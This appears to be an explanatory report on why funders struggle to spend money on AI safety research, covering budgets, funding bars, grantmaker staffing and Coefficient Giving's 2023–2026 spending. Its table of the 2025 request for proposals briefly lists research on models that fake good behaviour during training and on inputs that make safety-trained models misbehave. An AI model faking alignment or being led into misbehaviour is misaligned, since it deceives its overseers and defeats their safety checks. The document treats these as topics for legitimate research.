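# Why money for AI safety research is hard to spend: limits of absorptive capacity

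## How much money there is and what can limit spending it

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through human misuse. The companies that build these systems do part of this work, and universities and independent nonprofits do much of the rest. Philanthropic funders pay for a good share of that outside work. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), began supporting the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking about it. Funding has since grown quickly, and shareholders in AI companies have pledged far more money than the field has yet handled. Good research has been harder to expand, and some funders admit they have spent too slowly.

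This problem is usually called limited absorptive capacity. Economists use the term for countries that receive more aid than they can use well, and the same sense applies to research funding. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn into useful work in a given time without the value per dollar falling below the minimum the funder accepts. Management scholars use the term differently, for a firm's ability to recognise and apply outside knowledge.

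That lowest acceptable value per dollar is the funding bar. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in one of the organisation's funds as in any other. If one fund yields more, money should move there until the difference disappears. The funder then backs any opportunity that meets the bar. An organisation's room for more funding is the additional money it could use at or above the bar. A research group that could spend $4 million a year well, and already expects $3 million from other donors, has room for $1 million more.

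Grantmakers investigate possible grants and recommend which to make. In passive grantmaking, they judge the applications that arrive. They often prompt those applications with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on topics the funder has named, as Coefficient Giving did for technical AI safety in 2025. In active grantmaking, they find a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to run it, which takes far more staff time per dollar at the outset. A funder can also delegate these decisions through regranting, which gives chosen individuals a budget to grant as they see fit.

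### The supply of money

Some funders publish how much they give to AI safety. For others, outsiders have to estimate the amount from grant lists, websites and job advertisements, and these figures are marked "est." The 2026 figures date from mid-year.

| Funder | To AI safety in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M (est.) | $1B (est.) | 2025 is the sum of public grants from two of its funds; unpublished grants are missing |
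| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $350M (est.) | Mostly donors' money that moves on its advice; 2026 is the first half-year doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (est.) | A guess from its first $130M of grants and a $1B plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M (est.) | $100M | Plan from a job advertisement; may include its other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | $20M–$40M | Money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; mostly for AI risk |
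| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (est.) | Academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M (est.) | New in 2026; partly other funders' money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M a year (est.) | no separate figure | Three years' fundraising of $30M, spread evenly |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M (est.) | Public platform with regranting; 2026 is the first half-year doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M (est.) | A planned tenfold rise on its first $400,000 |
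| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M a year (est.) | no separate figure | No recent payout report |

The figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, but the overlap is probably small. The totals' dependence on Coefficient Giving matters more, since it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total.

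Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The $400 million figure is larger because it also includes policy work and field-building. The $1 billion estimate for 2026 is somewhat doubtful, because it would mean spending about as much on AI safety in one year as the organisation spent on all causes in 2025. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because if he had to choose, he would rather prepare for growth in 2027 and 2028. But in July he said in a public discussion that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster.

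The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. It held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. Almost all of this is equity, and the Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand. None of its 2025 grants went to AI safety. They went to 208 community organisations for things like youth technology training and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

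The Foundation planned much larger spending for 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its board chair, Taylor (2026), promised at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6 percent of the stake. That money covers four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, community grants, and what the Foundation calls AI resilience. The resilience programme covers children's use of AI and defence against biological threats as well as the safety of AI models, so an estimate of $250 million for safety research, a quarter of the $1 billion, looks generous. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The company gives separately, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for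 The Alignment Project, a fund that supports independent research on AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, could add more than all of these. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the last private share price in late October, the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offer price a few weeks later, it came to $112 billion, though the founders had promised nothing more (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report). Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions"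 of intent, and the founders have yet to decide on timing, amounts or recipients (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic and its other staff have also set aside shares. The company put 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the close on 23 November, the third day of trading. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at about $95 a share. With the Public Benefit Fund, the total excluding the founders is $156 billion at that price, or $144 billion at the 23 November close.

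Hardly any of this money had moved by late November 2026. The co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after the offering, and most other holders face a limit of up to 180 days, which would probably end in spring 2027. However, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has already made some gifts and commitments, including $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in charities. None of these is for safety research. The closest is $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending.

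Nobody knows what share of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety, but even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. If the founders gave away 1 percent of their $112 billion pledge each year, all of it to AI safety, they would give double the combined 2025 total from all funders in the table.

The law does little to determine how quickly this money is spent. American private foundations must pay out a minimum share of their assets every year, but Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, and The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that the requirement does not apply to it. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation either. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants at any time and have no annual payout rule. So the people in charge choose how much to spend each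 year, and then have to find somewhere to spend it. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying philanthropic capital is "not an automatic step".

### Four limits on a year's spending

A simple model helps to show what the difficulty consists of. A funder's spending in a year can be no greater than its budget. Nor can it exceed what its grantmakers are able to place, which is their number times the dollars each can handle. It also cannot exceed the number of fundable proposals times the average grant, or the number of available people times what each costs to employ and equip. Actual spending is whichever of the four amounts is smallest:

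Spending = min (budget, grantmakers × dollars each, proposals × average grant, people × cost per person)

A hypothetical funder has a budget of $100 million. Its eight grantmakers can each place $10 million, for a total of $80 million. It can find 120 fundable proposals averaging $500,000, for a total of $60 million. The field has 350 people available to do the work at $200,000 each, for a total of $70 million. The funder therefore spends $60 million and has $40 million left over. Economists would call the supply of proposals the binding constraint, meaning the limit that holds spending down.

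| Invented case ($M) | Budget | Grantmakers | Proposals | People | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Budget doubles | 200 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Four more grantmakers | 100 | 120 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 40 more fundable proposals | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 more proposals and 100 more people | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

Doubling the budget just increases the amount left unspent. Hiring more grantmakers solely to judge applications doesn't raise spending either, because the original eight already had time to spare. Forty more proposals, worth $20 million in total, raise spending by only $10 million, because the field runs out of people at $70 million. A large gift can therefore leave a field largely unchanged, and a remedy that worked for one funder can fail for another.

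Funders differ widely in their average grant size. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million and Manifund's about $26,000, so the same number of proposals would absorb nearly seventy times as much money at Coefficient Giving as at Manifund. The number of good applications alone is therefore a poor guide to how much money a field can absorb.

In practice funders can trade one input for another, but the model treats the four amounts as fixed independently. For example, the funder's grantmakers can place $20 million more than the proposals are worth. Suppose one of them stops judging applications and instead uses active grantmaking to start 20 new projects in a year, at $500,000 each. The other seven can place $70 million, the 140 proposals are now worth $70 million, and spending rises from $60 million to $70 million with no new hires. A real grantmaker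 might not manage this in a year. Coefficient Giving says that enlarging existing grants and creating new organisations compete for scarce grantmaker time, and that new organisations take more labour at first but can add more capacity later.

Money can also increase the number of people available, though with a delay. A fellowship is a paid programme of some months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, and it may add to the supply of researchers. A research manager supports and directs researchers' work without necessarily setting its scientific agenda, which may let one senior scientist oversee more juniors. Bundled support, a grant that combines cash with compute, expert advice, engineering or help in founding an organisation, may let a funder get more work from the same number of people. Each should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with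 what would have happened without it. If the newcomers in a fellowship would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship has not increased the number of available people.

Higher pay can raise spending without producing more research. Raising the cost per person in the example from $200,000 to $250,000 increases the people limit from $70 million to $87.5 million, with the same 350 people at work. In the starting case, spending stays at $60 million because proposals are still the binding limit. Once the 40 extra proposals exist, people become the binding limit and the funder can spend more, but it gets no more research unless the higher salaries attract or keep researchers it would otherwise have lost. They might well do so, since Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies, and that he expects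 to support higher pay elsewhere in the field. Still, a rise in spending is weak evidence of a rise in absorptive capacity, because the definition also requires value per dollar to hold up, and the four-limit model doesn't include value.

### Why "unspent" depends on the bar

The model accounts for value only through the word "fundable". Whether a proposal is fundable depends on both the proposal and the funder's standards, so two funders can disagree about whether the same field can absorb more money.

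Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best available grant returns 12 units of value per dollar and that returns fall steadily as a funder works down its list. After x million dollars, the next dollar returns v(x) = 12 − x/10 units. One funder sets its bar at 6 units per dollar and another sets it at 2. Each has $100 million and, for simplicity, no shortage of grantmakers or researchers.

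| Already spent ($M) | Return on the next dollar | Bar of 6 | Bar of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | funds | funds |
| 40 | 8 | funds | funds |
| 60 | 6 | stops | funds |
| 80 | 4 | – | funds |
| 100 | 2 | – | budget and bar reached |

The funder with the higher bar stops at $60 million and concludes that the field cannot absorb the remaining $40 million. The funder with the lower bar spends everything and sees no problem. By the definition above, the same field has an absorptive capacity of $60 million for the first funder and $100 million for the second, and both figures are correct.

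Which funder is using its money better depends on what else the last $40 million could do. Spent on AI safety, it would return an average of 4 units per dollar, or 160 million units in total. If the best alternative returns 6 units per dollar, the money would produce 240 million units there, and the funder with the high bar was right to stop. If the best alternative returns only 2, the money would produce 80 million units, and stopping was a waste. Readers therefore learn very little from a funder's report of unspent money unless the funder also explains where it set its bar and why.

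Lowering the bar leaves the other limits in place. In the earlier example, moving the bar from 6 to 2 raises the number of fundable proposals from 120 to 200, at half a million dollars a grant. But spending rises only from $60 million to $70 million, because the field still has just 350 people.

Funders of AI safety say that money is hard to spend well, yet Berger also writes in the letter that funding still falls well short of the opportunities across Coefficient Giving's focus areas. Both claims can be true because those areas include global health and farm animal welfare, and the organisation weighs marginal returns within its causes and sometimes across them. Money that AI safety cannot use above the bar may therefore go to malaria prevention instead of sitting idle.

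The smooth curve also misleads because it covers only projects that somebody has already proposed. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants were far above the bar, and that the hard part was creating something to fund, which required its staff to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate an organisation. A project that would return 11 units per dollar is missing from the curve if nobody has proposed it. The high-bar funder's $40 million remainder gives no information about such projects, and their absence may do more harm than the slow spending does.

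The best alternative to a grant this year may also be a grant in the same field next year, when there are more researchers to fund. Whether to wait depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, and Berger writes that his organisation's leaders have been paying more attention to the possibility that it arrives soon. Suppose the high-bar funder set its bar at 6 because it expects a dollar to return 6 units next year. If it comes to think there is a one-in-three chance that next year's research will be too late to matter, the expected return on waiting drops from 6 units to 4. The funder should then lower its bar to 4 and spend $80 million this year instead of $60 million, even though the field has not changed.

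## What funders report about spending their budgets

Funders seldom publish how much of their budgets they failed to spend. Their staff explain the pace of spending in forum posts, annual reviews and job advertisements, most of which come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. The writers were usually asking readers for something, such as job applications or donations, which gave them reason to stress a shortage of staff or money. Coefficient Giving was both recruiting and fundraising in the autumn of 2025. The explanations are still worth following in order because they changed several times between 2023 and 2026.

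### 2023: short of money or short of staff

For some years before 2023, grantmakers had said that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left. In July 2023, Wentworth (2023) argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. John Wentworth works on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wasn't a grantmaker, but grantmakers had told him that Lightspeed Grants, a new funding round, attracted far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own research, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make.

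A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that it could use more money, and so did someone at FAR, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Another reader attributed the shortage of money to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's donors had given generously and set a low bar for grants, which drew new people and projects into the field. When that money disappeared, most of the people stayed and applied to the remaining funders.

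Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, described a different problem, a shortage of grantmaking staff. Ajeya Cotra, who ran its technical safety grantmaking, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had recommended about $25 million in such grants in 2022, and a similar sum by October 2023. She thought more staff could "pretty readily" double the amount, though she was recruiting at the time.

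Both accounts can be right, because the two funders made grants of very different sizes. One of Wentworth's readers counted the AI safety grants of 2022. Open Philanthropy had made 53 grants worth over $70 million, an average of about $1.3 million. (This total is larger than Cotra's because it covers more than technical research.) The Long-Term Future Fund had made 135 grants worth about $5 million, an average of $38,000, and its managers apparently worked part-time. The Long-Term Future Fund ran out of money, while Open Philanthropy had money but too little staff time. The reader suspected that a known organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an unknown individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, since the paperwork was similar and the organisation was easier to trust.

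Staffing doesn't fully explain Open Philanthropy's pace in those years. Cotra noted that its technical grants in 2022 and 2023 were considerably larger than in the several years before, even though it had more staff on the subject between 2015 and 2021. Another of Wentworth's readers recalled that Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar after the FTX collapse because there was less money overall, as a funder would when money is the limit.

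### "Too slow" in 2024

*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. About half of that went to better tests of what AI agents can do. Berger called the rate of spending "too slow" and said the organisation was now catching up.

Berger blamed hiring for part of the delay. Open Philanthropy had searched for a senior outsider with long experience of technical AI safety but did not find one, and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late in the year. Berger also blamed disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. In hindsight, he thought the organisation had been slow to see that AI progress was making technical work more valuable, because researchers could increasingly test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

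That disappointment had little to do with the number of staff. Open Philanthropy underestimated the return on further technical grants, held back, and later decided that it had misjudged the value curve described above. In 2024, an outside observer could not have distinguished this from a shortage of good projects.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on AI. The answer depended partly on whether his staff could find projects able to use the money quickly and cost-effectively, and they had already begun a large public test of this.

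### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published in February 2025, offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. That was nearly as much as the technical team had committed in all of 2024. By March, Berger was describing $40 million as a minimum.

The call listed 21 research areas in five groups:

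| Group | Areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Finding inputs that make a safety-trained model misbehave |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | Testing when a model fakes good behaviour during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | Reading a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling |
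| Alternative approaches | 2 | New ideas for aligning superintelligent systems |

The staff marked eight areas as favourites and warned that three others faced a high bar. They admitted that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators already knew, and they didn't present it as a ranking by importance. They would consider other subjects but give priority to those on the list. The call was therefore a better test of demand in the fields the team could judge than of demand across AI safety.

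Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the team expected to reply within two weeks. It then asked the stronger applicants for research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. After that, a small grant usually needed only a short video call, while a large one required longer discussion. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could fund computing and other research expenses, a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, or an existing nonprofit. They could also fund a new organisation, though the bar for that was higher.

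Open Philanthropy called the exercise "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for funding. To get a full picture, it made it easy to enter and encouraged people to write in even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants the team had asked to revise and resubmit. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), in the version posted after the deadline, warned that late applicants would face a high bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages. The target for a decision also changed, from about two months after the application to about two months after the full proposal.

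Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many received grants or how much the call awarded, so outsiders can't confirm that the total passed $40 million. In its March 2026 letter, it said only that the call "helped" to more than triple its technical giving, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. If the call had awarded exactly $40 million, the team would have had to award the other $117 million elsewhere, two and a half times its entire 2024 total. A figure above $40 million therefore seems likely, though a few large grants outside the call could account for much of the difference. FAR, which had wanted money in 2023, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving and several other funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

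The main public clue to the result of the experiment is a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from November 2025, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). The team reported "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. It said that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it had only three grantmakers, and that more staff might allow it to reopen the call, perhaps permanently. The team had evidently received more proposals than it could fully assess, but it did not report whether there were also more good proposals than it had money to fund.

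### From $40 million to over $140 million

Jake Mendel, who had joined the technical team about a year earlier, reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled over the previous year.

Other statements from Coefficient Giving give different sums for the same two years. The largest are in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September update by the head of its grantmaking in both fields.

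| Reported by | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, March 2025 | Commitments to technical research projects | about $50M | – |
| Coefficient Giving, job advertisement, November 2025 | Technical team's grants | $40M | over $130M (expected) |
| Mendel, November 2025 | Technical team's grants | $40M | over $140M (expected) |
| Coefficient Giving, letter, March 2026 | All technical safety giving | $46M | $157M |
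| Coefficient Giving, update, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M |

The first four rows describe roughly the same activity, and rounding, cut-off dates and the treatment of a few grants could explain nearly all the differences between them. Technical giving grew three- to fourfold whichever pair of figures is used. The last row also includes field-building, which brings people into the subject through courses, fellowships and career grants, and security, which covers work such as protecting AI models from theft. If the $46 million and $157 million are part of these wider totals, the other programmes came to $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. On that assumption, technical research grew by about 240 percent and the other programmes by about 60 percent. The outside estimate of $400 million for 2025 also counts policy work.

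Mendel also claimed that the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed roughly constant as spending grew, so the team had tripled its best grants along with its marginal ones. This was the team's own judgement. Mendel introduced it with "we think", gave no measure of impact or method, and was writing to persuade people to apply for jobs on the team. The judgement must also have been largely a forecast, because projects under the 2025 call would typically last six months to two years and few could have finished by November.

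For Mendel's claim to be true, the supply of good projects within the team's reach must have roughly tripled in a year. On the value curve from the previous section, where the next dollar returns v(x) = 12 − x/10 units, the average return on the first X million dollars is 12 − X/20. A funder that spends $20 million gets an average of 11 units per dollar. If it triples its spending to $60 million, the average drops 18 percent, to 9. The average stays at 11 only if the curve stretches to v(x) = 12 − x/30, so that the field offers three times as many grants at every level of quality.

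Mendel said he spent most of his time trying to improve the proposals he received, by writing calls for proposals, pitching research topics to promising scientists and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of compute. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million, and they founded Theorem, a company that builds tools to prove software correct. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A fellow grantmaker said the team would have made fewer and worse grants in two specialist areas without Mendel's knowledge of them.

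Other explanations are possible. Berger's letter says that better AI systems were making experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025, which would have improved the available projects regardless of who judged them. The team was also catching up. If it had passed over good grants in earlier years, it could triple its spending once from that backlog without lowering quality. Hiring three times as many grantmakers again might not produce the same result.

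One reader of Mendel's post questioned how Coefficient Giving judges impact. He had criticised the organisation in an earlier post, and after speaking with its staff three times he concluded that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding needed to recognise work on the hardest parts of alignment. If he is right, impact per dollar could have stayed constant by the team's standards even though better-informed grantmakers would have spent the money quite differently. The growth in grant spending is well documented, but the claim that impact per dollar stayed constant is the opinion of the people who made the grants.

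### 2026: people, not funding

By the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving was telling potential applicants, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding," in a post that advertised more than ten openings (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate and act on.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance, made the same case in May. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that one fewer hire usually meant that millions of dollars would "just sit in an account for another year". His team had moved towards active grantmaking and closed its governance RFP to free staff for it.

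A commenter who sometimes judges grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and MATS, a fellowship programme. The fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two on applications and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund must be doing harm.

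Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It wants money from a wider range of donors, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with the extra money, but less than the funding bar requires.
- Its room for more funding appeared after its last grant, and the staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for an investigation.

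Only the last two reasons concern staff time. Coefficient Giving would still leave gaps below its bar unfilled if it hired more grantmakers. Muehlhauser didn't say how many of the commenter's five cases fell under each reason, so the exchange doesn't show how much of the shortfall extra staff would remove.

Coefficient Giving had made the point about donors central to an appeal the previous October, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It called efforts to reduce AI risk "profoundly underfunded", weeks before its technical team told job applicants that grantmakers were its bottleneck. It argued that the source of a dollar matters. A conservative policy group benefits from donors its audience recognises as conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures declines some opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding.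 Many grantees also want no more than a minority of their money from any one funder, so a dollar from elsewhere can allow Good Ventures to give another. Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. That estimate comes from a fundraising appeal that doesn't show how it was calculated, but the reasoning is sound, because one donor can run out of places to put its money while organisations it can't or shouldn't support go short.

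Spending grew much faster after the spring than the complaints about staff, or Berger's caution in March, would suggest. In September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion across technical safety, security and field-building, which makes the outside estimate of $1 billion look less doubtful. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It still named staff time as the main obstacle.

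It had managed this largely by making bigger grants and deciding faster. It had made most of its grants above $20 million in AI safety and other catastrophic risks since January. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The largest AI safety grant in the organisation's history, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and slightly exceeded the technical team's total giving for 2025.

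In terms of the four-limit model, Coefficient Giving had sharply raised the dollars each grantmaker could place. As long as some organisations can take very large grants, staff time therefore limits the number of projects a funder can examine much more than it limits total spending. Such a funder can spend its budget while still neglecting small or unfamiliar projects, and it examines each dollar less closely. Coefficient Giving says it prioritises impact over spending and expects to keep refusing many good proposals, but it hasn't published evidence on whether value per dollar stayed as high during this increase.

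The billion dollars also consists of commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received a recommendation for more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, received one for $68 million over three. Together these grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 total but, if spent evenly, pay for about $58 million of work a year. The grantees still have to hire people to do that work, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them.

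Other funders have reported less. Longview Philanthropy more than doubled the money it directed between 2024 and 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, by its own account, is still the clearest case of a funder running short of money. Schmidt Sciences and the governments that fund AI safety don't seem to have reported either a shortage or a surplus they couldn't spend.

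### Why a crowded call can leave money unspent

Calls for proposals often attract requests for many times the available money, but this doesn't show that money is short. In a hypothetical example, three funders each receive 800 applications for $500,000 apiece, or $400 million per funder. The last funder chooses at random which applications to examine.

| Invented call | Budget | Applications above the bar | Applications examined | Grants made | Unspent |
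|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of good projects | $50M | 80 | 800 | 80 | $10M |
| Short of money | $40M | 200 | 800 | 80 | $0 |
| Short of staff | $100M | 200 | 320 | 80 | $60M |

All three calls are oversubscribed and fund one application in ten, but the remedies differ. An extra $20 million would produce 40 more good grants from the funder that is short of money and none from the other two.

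The number of applications a funder receives depends heavily on how much effort applying takes. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and invited applications from people who might decline a grant, so even a very large number would have been weak evidence of demand for serious projects. Applicants also approach several funders at once, so the same researchers may well have been counted in two or three overwhelmed grant rounds in 2023.

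A grant programme's success rate depends on the quality of the applications, the size of the budget and whether one counts all applicants or only those shortlisted. By UK AISI's figures, the British government's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applicants (about 7 percent) and 60 of the 101 it shortlisted (59 percent). A low rate could result from too little money, too few good proposals or too little time to read them.

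An unspent balance is more informative, because it shows that the budget was not the limit at the funder's chosen bar. It does not show whether the funder lacked good projects or staff. To distinguish the two, a funder would have to report how many proposals it judged good enough but turned down, and how many it never properly examined. Coefficient Giving's remarks about triage suggest that its technical team was short of staff in 2025, but it has released neither number.

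Funders can also hold money because they plan to spend it over many years. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and by 2024 Good Ventures was already approaching the yearly spending this plan requires. Money it holds back one year remains available later, so whether that money counts as unspent depends on how quickly the two meant to spend it.

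## Too few people to evaluate grants

Somebody has to find each grant, question the applicant and defend the choice to senior colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides this work into five stages, which vary somewhat between its teams.

| Stage | The grantmaker's part | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest | Talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior staff | No set time |
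| Investigation | Goes through the plan, the risks and the budget with the grantee | 1–3 months, or 4–6 for complex and multi-year grants |
| Conditional approval | Writes a fuller case for managers and leaders, who decide | 1–2 weeks |
| Formal approval | Hands over to colleagues and an outside partner, such as Good Ventures, for legal checks and payment | Median of 22 days for American nonprofits in 2024, 76 for foreign universities |
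| Evaluation and close | Asks about progress, often every six months, and considers a renewal | Until the grant ends |

Applicants to Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance first sent a short expression of interest and then a full proposal, and Coefficient aimed to answer each within three weeks. If every step took the longest time in its usual range, an American nonprofit would receive its money about five and a half months after sending the first form. The grantmaker spends most of their working time on a grant investigating it and writing the case for it. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead.

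Julian Hazell worked on Coefficient's AI governance team for two and a half years and left in early 2026 for the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. His *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) explains that even passive grantmaking involves much more than accepting or rejecting applications. A grantmaker may ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and cut another, tie the second half of the money to milestones, or suggest a hire. The grantmaker then has to persuade the people who approve grants, who rarely know the subfield and may not see the merit of a proposal that seems obviously good to a specialist. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as hiring, advising grantees, writing strategy memos and introducing people to each other.

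A grantmaker who works 46 weeks a year and spends a third of that time on other things has about 31 weeks left for grants. Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, so giving away $30 million in a year at that size would take about 17 grants, with less than two weeks for each.

Renewals take part of that time too. Coefficient investigates them much as it does new grants, with more attention to progress, but it can skip the first stage if the sum isn't much larger than before. Coefficient Giving says its farm animal team aims to begin at least three months before the old grant ends. A grantmaker who makes 17 two-year grants a year could face 17 renewals a year from the third year on, in addition to any new applicants. Some renewals go through very quickly, but staff choose to spend longer on others, pressing the grantee to be more ambitious or helping with an important hire.

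Active grantmaking takes the most time per dollar granted. Muehlhauser, the head of Coefficient's governance team, argues in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it is necessary because funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support, such as technology for verifying international AI treaties.

### Dollars per grantmaker

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in this figure, which took him 20 minutes to produce. It rises to perhaps 70 to 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs.

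If these people direct $1 billion a year, each full-time investigator is responsible for $17 million to $33 million, or $11 million to $14 million on the wider count. The estimates of funders' 2026 giving in the first section add up to $1.8 billion, which would mean $30 million to $60 million per full-time investigator.

Muehlhauser claimed in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. So he expects a newcomer to match or exceed the average experienced grantmaker worldwide. That is believable at Coefficient because it makes large grants. Its technical team gave $157 million in 2025 and had three grantmakers late in the year, or about $52 million per grantmaker.

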